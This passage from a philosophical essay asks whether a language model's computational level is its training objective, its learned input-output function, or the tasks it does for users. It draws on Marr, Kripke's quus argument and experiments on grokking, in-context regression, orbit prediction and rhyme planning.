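When a user types a request, no software computes a loss, and usually no document exists whose next token the answer has to match. It may therefore seem odd to explain what the model is doing now by a quantity it was last trained to improve months ago. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly calls the objective a constraint on the system and not a description of it. Kelly suggests that describing a language model by its objective is like describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the tributaries it has. For example, networks develop "induction heads", components that help to continue repeated patterns in a text, and nobody could infer these from the loss formula.

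Marr's computational level was not meant to describe components, which partly answers the objection. Kelly accepts next-token prediction as the computational level and locates the gap at the algorithmic level.

The rest of the reply depends on distinguishing the loss from the probabilities that would minimise it. Each time it runs, a trained language model computes probabilities close to those, because it was trained to reduce the loss, but it doesn't compute the loss itself. Similarly, a lens focuses light because an optician ground it to minimise blur, even though nobody measures the blur once the customer is wearing the glasses.

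This reply works, but it changes the objective view, which now identifies the computational level with the ideal mapping that minimizes the loss rather than with the loss itself. In the earlier example, the ideal mapping gives 0.7 and 0.3, while the function view would use the 0.6 and 0.4 that the network actually computes. The ideal is also harder to define for a finished model. If a user types something no one has written before, the true probabilities have to be those of the texts that people would have written after it, and it is unclear what determines them.

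### Identical weights from a different objective

Suppose engineers train network A to predict text, then train a second network, B, to copy it. They give both networks the same inputs and adjust B's weights until its probabilities match A's, a technique known as distillation. Imagine that B ends up with exactly the same weights as A, so the two networks give the same probabilities for every possible input. If the training objective alone determines what a network computes, A predicts text and B imitates a network. No test of the finished networks could reveal this difference, so one may doubt that they compute different things.

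The difference affects what counts as an error. Suppose A gives "letter" and "book" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A's expected loss as a text predictor is then about 0.02 nats above the minimum. B gives the same probabilities, so it has no error as a copy of A.

A defender of the objective view can reply that B's history includes A's training. B turns "chanted" into "changed" because A does, and A does because of the text it learned from, so copying only adds a step to the explanation. The same reply applies if engineers train B only to reduce the difference between each of its weights and the corresponding weight in A. That objective doesn't mention language and would be a poor explanation of anything B writes, but the text that shaped A would still be a good one.

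A machine that prints random numbers could, by coincidence, print A's weights. This network has no history of being trained to predict text, so the defender has to say that it computes the same probabilities as A but that nothing explains why they suit internet text. Philosophers who hold the selected-effects view, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it, accept a similar verdict about organs that arise by chance. The verdict is consistent, and it is less strange than it sounds, since two identical foot-shaped marks can have different explanations if a foot made one and rain made the other.

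Still, the reply has a drawback. In the copying cases, the source of the structure in the weights explains the behaviour, and the objective of the latest training run may have little to do with it. Someone who has only the weights may be unable to identify that source.

A milder version of the problem arises without any coincidence. The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the weights, so an engineer who could somehow minimise the divergence alone would adjust them in the same way, on average, as one who minimised the whole loss. The two objectives differ in value for every model, but the same model minimises both. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better at common tasks. A network trained to fill in missing words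 might well show the same effects. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence that these models learned the statistics of text than that they compute next-token prediction in particular.

### Frequency as a rival explanation

That concession leads to a simpler explanation. Perhaps the models do well on tasks that were common in their training data and badly on tasks that were rare, and the objective explains nothing more. A student who has practised long division a thousand times and square roots twice will do better at long division, whatever the reward for studying.

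McCoy and colleagues can answer that their account already includes frequency, since the training distribution is one of its three factors. That is fair, but it makes the account harder to refute and leaves open how much the objective explains. A better answer is that we can't predict anything from frequency without saying how the system uses it. Seeing a sentence often could make a network better at recognising it, producing it or both. The Bayesian analysis implies that the probability of the output should usually matter more than that of the input.

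Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same function. If GPT-4 had simply learned that function from many examples, it should have done equally well in both directions. With ordinary sentences, it decoded 51% correctly but encoded only 21%. The correct output was likely English when decoding and a string that looks like gibberish when encoding. Reversing a list of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was an ordinary sentence and 86% when the input was one.

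The asymmetry between decoding and encoding could have other causes. Web pages may contain more examples of decoding, and a model may write out its steps in only one direction. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o listed the letter mappings and decoded a message correctly, then encoded one without listing them and got it wrong. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train several networks on the same text with different objectives and compare their errors. Without that comparison, the asymmetry is moderate evidence that producing likely text matters beyond familiarity, and familiarity probably explains much of the rest.

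### How the objective fares as a computational-level account

The objective view is strongest at prediction. From a short analysis of the training problem, McCoy and colleagues predicted where models would fail on tasks as different as counting and decoding, and even what some of the wrong answers would be. Marr wanted a theory to allow such predictions before anyone ran the program. However, the predictions are only comparative. The analysis implies that models should decode likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones, but not that GPT-4 should decode 51% of the likely ones rather than 80%. Accuracy can rise a lot without changing that pattern, as o1's much higher scores show.

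This account also leaves the algorithm open, as Marr required. Many different networks could approximate the same probabilities, and the Bayesian derivation doesn't specify how any of them does it. The account relies on facts about the machinery only when it appeals to architecture to explain why a model is imperfect.

The training objective also provides a clear standard of error, which is the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the text. For the enciphered message about names, "changed" is wrong by both this standard and the user's. The two standards differ wherever people usually write something false.

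The training objective only partly specifies a definite mapping. It defines an ideal set of probabilities for every context, but nobody can write those probabilities down, and most of what is interesting about them is unknown. A related complaint appears in *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), which concerns research on human reading. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of a word's probability, the same quantity as the loss on a token, and psychologists calculate it with language models to predict how people process sentences. The paper argues that a computational-level theory has to make the computed function clear enough for researchers to discern its basic properties, and that a number from an opaque model does not. The same complaint applies to explaining a language model only by saying "it predicts the next token". Unlike Marr's filter formula, the formula for the loss only scores candidate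 mappings, and the best one still has to be discovered.

The hardest of Marr's requirements for the training objective to meet is explaining why the computation is appropriate. The logarithm in the loss is well justified, since a model gets the lowest average loss only by giving the true probabilities, and training explains why the network has the weights it has. But neither fact explains why predicting internet text is an appropriate thing to compute, in the way that fairness to shoppers explains why a cash register should add. McCoy and colleagues explain the objective's productivity by what a network can learn from it. Predicting what follows "In summary" gives practice in summarising, and predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" gives practice in arithmetic. That is a reason for choosing next-token prediction, but it depends on summarising and arithmetic being valuable.

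## The learned function as the answer

The function view identifies the computational level with the mapping that the trained weights carry out. It thereby avoids a difficulty with the objective view, which explains a running model by a loss that was computed only during training.

### What the mapping includes

Let V be the vocabulary and L the context limit, the largest number of tokens the network can take in at once. The learned function is then

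f: sequences of at most L tokens from V → probability distributions over V.

The learned function assigns exactly one distribution to every permitted sequence, whether or not the sequence makes sense. The set of permitted sequences is finite but enormous. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a limit of 4,096 tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there would be about 10^16,384 sequences of that length, nearly all of them gibberish.

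The text a user sees also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, and "sat" is the most likely token after "The cat", then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same text, as Højer points out in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025).

If the software draws at random instead, it usually first sharpens or flattens the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The earlier model gives "letter" 0.6 and "book" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. The software now picks "letter" more often, although the learned function still gives it 0.6.

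A chat assistant also contains more than its network. Developers often put hidden instructions in front of the user's message. These are part of the input, so a model can be formal in one product and chatty in another while computing the same function. A calculator that the model can call is outside the function. If the software sends 328 × 7/5 + 31 to a calculator and pastes in 490.2, the system has done the calculation, but the network has only written the request and copied the result.

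### The argument for the function view

The case for the function view runs as follows:

1. A computational-level account has to state what a system computes.
2. What a system computes is what it does when it runs.
3. When a language model's network runs, it maps a token sequence to next-token probabilities.
4. That mapping does not depend on how the network got its weights or on what anyone wants from it.
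5. Specifying the mathematical function is the core of a computational-level account, as Egan holds.
6. So the computational level of a language model is its learned function.

The fourth premise removes the puzzle about copied networks, since two networks with identical weights compute the same thing whatever their histories.

The second premise is easier to doubt. Marr wrote that the computational theory of a process depends only on the information-processing task to be solved. On the function view, the theorist instead starts from the device and takes whatever it does as the task. Egan's support is also partial, because her full theory includes facts about the environment.

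### A list of pairs or a rule

The fifth premise is also ambiguous, because "function" can mean a set of input-output pairs or a rule for producing them. The squaring function, as a set, contains (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. One rule for producing these pairs is "multiply n by itself", and another is "add the first n odd numbers". For 3, the first rule gives 3 × 3 and the second gives 1 + 3 + 5, both of which equal 9.

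A language model defines a definite set of input-output pairs. The weights and the arithmetic the network performs on them provide a rule that generates these pairs, but that rule belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, since a different network could produce the same pairs by other steps. A computational-level account has to state what the pairs have in common, as the laws of addition do for the cash register, and nobody has such a statement for a whole language model.

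Correct pairs don't show which rule produced them, either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models two numbers and a written procedure for adding them: add the last digits and the carry, record the result, drop those digits and repeat. The models had to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an older open model, got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote out the procedure correctly for only 24 of those 90. It reached the other 66 answers some other way, or at least wrote down steps that did not lead to them.

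### No why and no mistakes

A mapping alone doesn't explain why computing it is appropriate, or show which of its regularities deserve an explanation. Shagrir and Bechtel illustrate this with animal heat, which physiologists can measure precisely and spent about a hundred years trying to explain. They stopped around 1930, when they recognised that heat was a waste product. Animals store usable energy in a molecule called ATP, and how cells make ATP became a major research topic. Both quantities were regular, but only ATP mattered for what the animal had to do. A learned function likewise includes both the model's ability to convert temperatures and any odd preference it has between two spellings of a name, and listing the function's input-output pairs doesn't show which of these deserves an explanation.

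A more serious problem is that this view leaves almost no room for error. A system makes an error when its output differs from the output it should give. If the model's task is to compute whatever its weights compute, the two can differ only when the hardware fails, as when a damaged chip corrupts a number. GPT-4's answer of 457.6 would then be correct, because it was the value of GPT-4's function for that input.

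Philosophers faced this problem when debating what people mean by their words. One proposal, dispositionalism, says that a person means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer with the sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes someone who regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". We would like to say that this person is trying to add and getting it wrong, but a dispositionalist who infers the function from the answers can only say that the person means something other than addition.

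A language model is in the same position as that person whenever its weights make a wrong answer likely. People's slips often vary from one occasion to the next, so we can compare them with what the person usually does. But a network with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever it gets the same input, so its mistakes are as much a part of the function as its correct answers.

A complete listing of the learned function would therefore include every quirk without explaining any of them. It would not help with prediction either, because the only practical way to look up an entry is to run the network. Marr made the same complaint about early artificial intelligence programs. To explain something with the learned function, we have to idealise it by describing a simpler function and treating some of the real outputs as departures from it.

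### Competence and performance

Linguists have long idealised in this way. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the limits of memory and attention. Marr said that Chomsky's theory of competence in English syntax was exactly what he meant by a computational theory. The blog post *linguistics from marrian perspective* (2016) proposes that a grammar belongs at Marr's top level, as a function that relates sound to meaning. The function's domain has to be unbounded because people can produce and understand an unbounded number of new sentences.

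The standard example is a sentence such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. English grammar allows it, but most people cannot follow it. Linguists attribute the difficulty to limited working memory, which also explains why such sentences get harder with each level of nesting. That explanation gives them an independent reason to leave the difficulty out of the grammar.

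*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current language models offer no such reason, because nothing suggests that more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences. That seems right for a single run of a network, but it is less convincing for a model that can write out intermediate steps, since GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when asked to work step by step. On the function view, however, those steps just lengthen the input. The model gives a better answer because the same function is applied to a different input, and this view gives no reason to treat the answer to that input as the true measure of the model's competence.

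*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests instead that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, their competence lies in the probabilities they assign to strings of text, and their performance in how they answer when prompted. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, or ask the model which is grammatical. The two methods can disagree, so the contrast is useful. But the model's answer also comes from its probabilities, given a different input. Both methods therefore test the same learned function, and treating one set of its outputs as the model's competence needs a justification from outside that function.

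*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes that dependence explicit. It defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions don't assume that a model "knows" anything, but they do require choosing a standard before saying what a model is competent at. The learned function does not provide that standard.

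### Plus and quus

Perhaps the behaviour itself could point to the right idealisation. If a model gets nearly every sum right, surely the function it approximates is addition. The philosopher Saul Kripke (1982), interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, produced the best-known argument against this kind of inference. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

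x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Everything this person has ever done with "plus" fits addition and quus equally well. Asked for 68 + 57, the person should answer 125 if "plus" has meant addition all along, and 5 if it has meant quus. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they were adding rather than quadding (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

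The function view rests on more than a record of past answers. The weights determine a response to "68 + 57" even if nobody ever types it, and an engineer can run the network to see what it is. Kripke's argument still applies, because one can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too large for the person ever to add. For a language model, these would be numbers too long for the context limit, so addition and the redefined quus would agree on every input the network can take.

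A similar case arises with inputs of ordinary length. Barman and colleagues report models that were nearly perfect on sums up to the greatest length in their training data, but whose accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. We could describe such a model as adding but failing at long numbers, or as flawlessly computing a function that matches addition up to a certain length. Both descriptions fit the same outputs, but the second is literally more accurate.

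In a 1984 lecture, Kripke extended the argument to machines. His central point, as Burgess (2016) reports it in *Kripke on Functionalism*, is that a device malfunctions only relative to the program it is considered to be carrying out, so "malfunctioning" does not name a physical property of the device. The same behaviour might be a breakdown in a machine for multiplying but normal operation in a machine for "nultiplying", a function that gives the product for numbers below some very large limit and zero otherwise. We settle whether a pocket calculator is malfunctioning by asking what its designers intended, but we couldn't do that for a machine that fell from the sky.

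*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle, in which we need to idealise a machine's behaviour to know what function it computes, and we need to know the function to idealise the behaviour. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, however, argues that the standard account of how physical systems compute functions can escape the circle.

If Kripke is right, the problem also affects the cash register, which has room for only so many digits and will eventually wear out. We still say that it adds, because its makers built it to add and shoppers need it to. So the function view is not alone in idealising, but it excludes the facts about design and use that usually justify doing so. Engineers chose the language model's loss and some rewards, but they did not design any part of the network to carry digits. We could say that the model is supposed to add because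 training rewarded correct sums or because users want them, but the first reason appeals to the objective and the second to the task.

### Errors as departures from a simpler function

A defender of the function view can reply that simplicity determines the idealisation, without appeal to designers or users. Suppose a network computes all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gets ten unrelated ones wrong. "It adds, with ten exceptions" is far shorter than a full list of its answers and almost as accurate. The ten exceptions can then count as errors because they depart from the simple function that the network approximates.

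The philosopher David Lewis gave Kripke a similar answer. Lewis held that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding is less natural because its definition needs an extra "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's objection that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. A researcher who only wants a compact description can accept this objection, because measures of description length exist even if none is uniquely correct.

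But choosing the simplest description goes wrong when the mistakes form a pattern. Suppose instead that the network gives 5 whenever one of the two numbers is 57, which affects 199 of the 10,000 sums. "It adds, except that it gives 5 if either number is 57" is short and fits every output, whereas "it adds" leaves 199 exceptions to list. The quus-like description is now the simpler one, and under it the network has made no mistakes. Real errors also form patterns. GPT-4 failed at nearly all the uncommon cipher shifts, so "it decodes common shifts" describes it more accurately than "it decodes shift ciphers", but under the first description the failures no longer count as mistakes.

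Interpretability, the study of the working parts inside a network, could provide further evidence. Claims about what language models do should draw on findings about their inner workings as well as their behaviour, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) urges. If researchers discovered that one part of the imaginary network computes 57 + 20 = 77 and a later part replaces the 77 with 5, they would have good reason to say that the network adds and then overwrites the result. If no part computed 77, the quus-like description would be better.

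A sceptic could reinterpret the adding part in a quus-like way too. But a researcher doesn't need a guarantee about infinitely many sums to find out what will happen when someone switches off the overwriting part. It is harder to decide whether the overwriting is a mistake. A cash register that adds up the prices and then replaces the total with a lower one on sale days has the same internal structure, but it is working properly because the shop meant to offer a discount.

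## Experiments in which objective, function and task come apart

Researchers can describe the whole function that a small network trained on artificial data computes. They can also state the task as a formula, work out which predictions would minimise the loss, and compare these with the network's predictions. Nobody can describe the whole function that a large language model computes, or write down the ideal next-token probabilities for internet text.

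### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network has to predict the answer.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The loss on the training pairs fell quickly, and the network soon got all of them right. The loss on the test pairs stayed high for thousands of passes through the data, then dropped suddenly after around 10,000 passes, and accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

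The objective stayed the same during training, but the learned function changed. At first it gave memorised answers for the training pairs and mostly wrong answers for all other pairs. Later it was addition modulo 113. Both functions give almost no loss on the training pairs, so that loss can't explain why the second replaced the first.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, explains most of this result. It favours networks that get the same answers with smaller weights. A memorised table gets more complex with every pair it stores, whereas a method of adding does not. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, the networks in this experiment never generalised. The amount of data also mattered, since networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised almost immediately. On the objective view, weight decay therefore has to count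 as part of the objective or as a constraint on optimising it.

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the two angles into the angle for their sum. It then gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 14, however, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, which is almost as good. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up scores for five values of k, which leaves the right answer well ahead of the others. When the researchers deleted any one of these five components from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they deleted everything else, it fell by 70%.

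Once the researchers knew the circuit, they could check how well its five components would have performed on their own earlier in training. The components' performance began to improve after about 1,400 passes, when the test loss was still flat. The circuit was essentially complete after about 9,400 passes, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. So for a long time the network contained a developing method of addition while still getting most of the test pairs wrong. Anyone who looked only at its outputs would have concluded that it had only a table of memorised answers.

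This real case resembles the imaginary network that computes 77 and then replaces it with 5. The circuit, unlike the list of outputs, gives researchers a reason to describe the late errors as interference with addition. That reason is partly retrospective, though, because they learned which five components to look for only from the finished network.

The task view describes the finished network best, since "addition modulo 113" is short, exact and true of nearly every input. But it doesn't describe the network during the first several thousand passes. The function view is accurate at every stage but doesn't explain the change from one stage to the next.

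Many passages in a large language model's training text appear only once, which makes a memorised table less useful than it is for this network. Nanda and colleagues found the same effect with five-digit addition. When they trained the network on new sums at every step, its training and test losses fell together, and a gap appeared only when they limited it to 700 examples. The circuit analysis is also hard to extend to large language models, because it took a great deal of manual work on a network that does one thing.

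### Regression from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers.

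Each prompt contains up to 16 examples, each made up of a list of eight numbers, x, and a result, y. The result is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by a hidden coefficient, plus random noise. The eight coefficients, w, stay the same throughout a prompt, and each choice of w counts as one task. The network has to predict every y from its x and the examples before it. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

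The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random from a normal distribution and used only those in training. Two predictors are therefore worth comparing.

The first is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, meaning that no predictor has a lower average loss on them. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on, with weights

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the examples so far. A training task that fits the examples well gets a large weight, and a task outside the training set gets none.

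The second is ridge regression, which chooses the w that minimises

Σ (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖².

The first term measures how badly w fits the examples, and the second pulls the estimate towards zero. This predictor is Bayes-optimal when w could be any set of coefficients drawn from the bell curve.

To see the difference in a simplified case with one coefficient, suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, σ² is 0.25, and a prompt contains the example x = 1, y = 2.2 ten times. The first predictor assigns almost all its probability to w = 3, because 3 fits the examples better than 1 and it allows no other value. Ridge regression estimates w as 22/10.25, or about 2.15. This is far better if w is really 2.2, but ridge regression does worse on the two training tasks because it doesn't use the fact that w can only be 1 or 3.

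With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main network behaved like the predictor for the training tasks, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then gave the network more examples of each task, without adding tasks, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training generally made the network more like the predictor for the training tasks. Above it, the network became more like ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as possible.

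The result above the threshold is surprising because the network had still trained on only a finite set of tasks. The first predictor would have had a lower loss on those tasks, so the network was not at the optimum for its own training distribution. To test whether the network just could not tell so many tasks apart, the researchers blurred the first predictor by replacing each training task with a small bell curve around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than the blurred predictor.

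This is a problem for the version of the objective view that came out of the lens comparison, which takes the computational level to be the ideal mapping that minimises the loss. For any finite set of tasks, that mapping is the first predictor, so this view is wrong above the threshold. A defender could reply that the real problem was always to predict new data from the same source, the bell curve from which the researchers drew the tasks. Ridge regression is then the ideal mapping, but the view no longer fits the networks trained on 64 tasks.

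The task view has the same difficulty. "Solve regression problems" fits the networks above the threshold, and "recognise which of these 64 problems this is" fits the ones below it, but we can't predict from either description when a network will switch from one task to the other.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a way to predict the change. They use rational analysis, Anderson's method of explaining behaviour as the best response to a problem under limits on computation. They call the predictor for the training tasks M, for memorising, and the one for the wider family G, for generalising. A network's output should then be a weighted average of the two:

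prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G.

The weight p depends on how long training has lasted and how many tasks there are. It comes from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, so their difference is the advantage of memorising. K_M and K_G are the predictors' complexities, which the researchers estimated as the compressed file size of each predictor's code and data. M has to store every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' outputs.

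Suppose the complexity term is 10, α is 0.5 and γ(L_G − L_M) is 0.02. After 10,000 steps the first term is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the total is −8 and the network should behave almost exactly like G. The two terms are equal at 250,000 steps. At a million steps the total is +10, and the network should behave almost exactly like M. Doubling the complexity term to 20 would quadruple the time to the crossover, to a million steps. These numbers are invented, but they show why networks with a moderate number of tasks first generalise and later memorise, and why, with many tasks, the second change can take too long for anyone to observe.

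Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification problem and on guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. They fitted its constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and held out the rest to check it. The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely without using any information about the weights. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation in those outputs on average.

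The formula relies on file size, a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the size of G's code by five to get a good fit. They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors but approached M faster, so the researchers expect the networks to match M better eventually. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for two million steps and saw no such shift towards M above its threshold. Both observations could be correct, since a network can approach G for a long time before it turns towards M.

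Rational analysis keeps a version of the objective view by adding a penalty for complexity. Part of the explanation then depends on how long a program for each predictor would be, which Marr would have put at the level of algorithms. But this analysis predicts which function a network will learn, and when, better than the loss or the task can alone.

These results are harder to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks had a lower penalty for complexity and memorised more, so we should not expect size alone to push a model towards the general method. A safer conclusion is that a model may not have learned the best mapping for its training data.

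### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

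Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. On new solar systems, it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to learn this new task.

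The predicted forces were inaccurate. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

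This result fits the objective view, because the loss concerned only positions. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The two boards are then nearly equivalent for predicting the next move.

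On the task view, the conclusion depends on how broadly one describes the task. The network was excellent at predicting orbits but poor at mechanics, so its success supports only the narrower description. On the function view, the network that outputs forces computes a different function from the one that predicted positions, because further training changes the weights. The experiment tests how readily the first network learns something new, which a list of its inputs and outputs doesn't include. To account for the result, the function view would have to include how the function changes with more training.

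The way the researchers presented the data may also have contributed to the failure. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had recovered the layout of space only roughly. They then trained transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates instead of tokens and adding noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable.

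What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With only two, their internal states contained an almost perfect record of the gravitational force. That makes sense, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration comes from the force. With 100 past positions, the force was less precise, but the networks represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. They also predicted better. The objective was the same in both cases, so the better solution to it was Kepler's, and the researchers got Newton's only by withholding information.

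Calling either network Keplerian or Newtonian may overstate the evidence. Liu and colleagues showed that one can read these quantities from the internal states, which is weaker than showing that the network uses them to make its predictions.

Neither experiment shows that large language models lack Newton's law, since these models train on textbooks that state it. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems with ten force values apiece, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. However, the test measures whether a model recognises an unlabelled quantity from ten numbers, which is different from knowing the law, and all three models are now old. For large language models too, accurate prediction, even on new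 cases of the same kind, is weak evidence about which principle a model has learned.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The networks trained specially for the experiments above were small, and each had a single job. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial chat models. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal state contained a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

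The finding seems to contradict the idea that a language model only predicts the next word. It does contradict the loose version, on which the model pays no attention to anything beyond that word. The objective itself is compatible with planning, because people who write couplets usually have a rhyme in mind, and their choice of rhyme affects the words in the middle of the line. The probability of the next word is therefore a sum over possible endings:

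P(next word) = Σ P(ending) × P(next word | ending),

where all the probabilities also depend on the text so far. Suppose that "rabbit" has a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4, and that the next word is "starving" 30% of the time in lines that end with "rabbit" and 5% in lines that end with "habit". The right probability for "starving" is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2. A network that took no account of the ending would find it harder to get this right.

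As with the prior and likelihood for ciphers, the formula implies only that a good predictor should behave as if it considered the endings, not that the network must represent one of them in advance. The objective view can therefore explain why planning is useful, but researchers could not have learned from it where to look for planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its planning may not come entirely from pretraining.

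The task view explains the finding more directly. A line has to make sense and end in a rhyme, and a writer who leaves the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word makes sense there. On the function view, the model's probabilities for the second line are the same whether it plans or not. The evidence for planning came from changing the model's internal state, so it is evidence about the algorithm.

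This experiment bears on large models more directly than the ones on small networks, because researchers looked inside a commercial model. But it is less systematic. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a qualitative study and proposes simpler measures of planning, which it applies to rhymes and question answering. A project page on Manifund, a site for funding research, reports that adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state works well for making it rhyme with a chosen sound. Researchers can therefore control the rhyme from inside the model, but the same method could also work on a model that normally chose its rhymes at the last moment.

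## The tasks done for users as the answer

On the task view, an explanation of a language model should start with what the user needs. The model computes a translation, a repaired program or a piece of advice, and the purpose of the computation is to meet that need. For example, someone who asks a chat assistant to translate a French letter into English may want to know whether their landlord is raising the rent. They have no interest in the model's training loss or its next-token probabilities.

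Marr explained the cash register in the same way, by what shoppers expect of a bill. The task view also provides a standard of error that users already accept. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a case in which this standard conflicts with the statistics of text. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone had heard yet, and a model trained before the move still completed "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The answer would correctly predict what people write, because most would still be writing "Warsaw", but it would name the wrong capital, and anyone using it to find a ministry would call it a mistake.

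A user's needs don't determine what the model computes, though. People use bricks to hold doors open, but a theory of bricks shouldn't begin with doors. Anyone who holds the task view needs a reason to think that translating is the model's own task and not only the goal of the person who wants a translation.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

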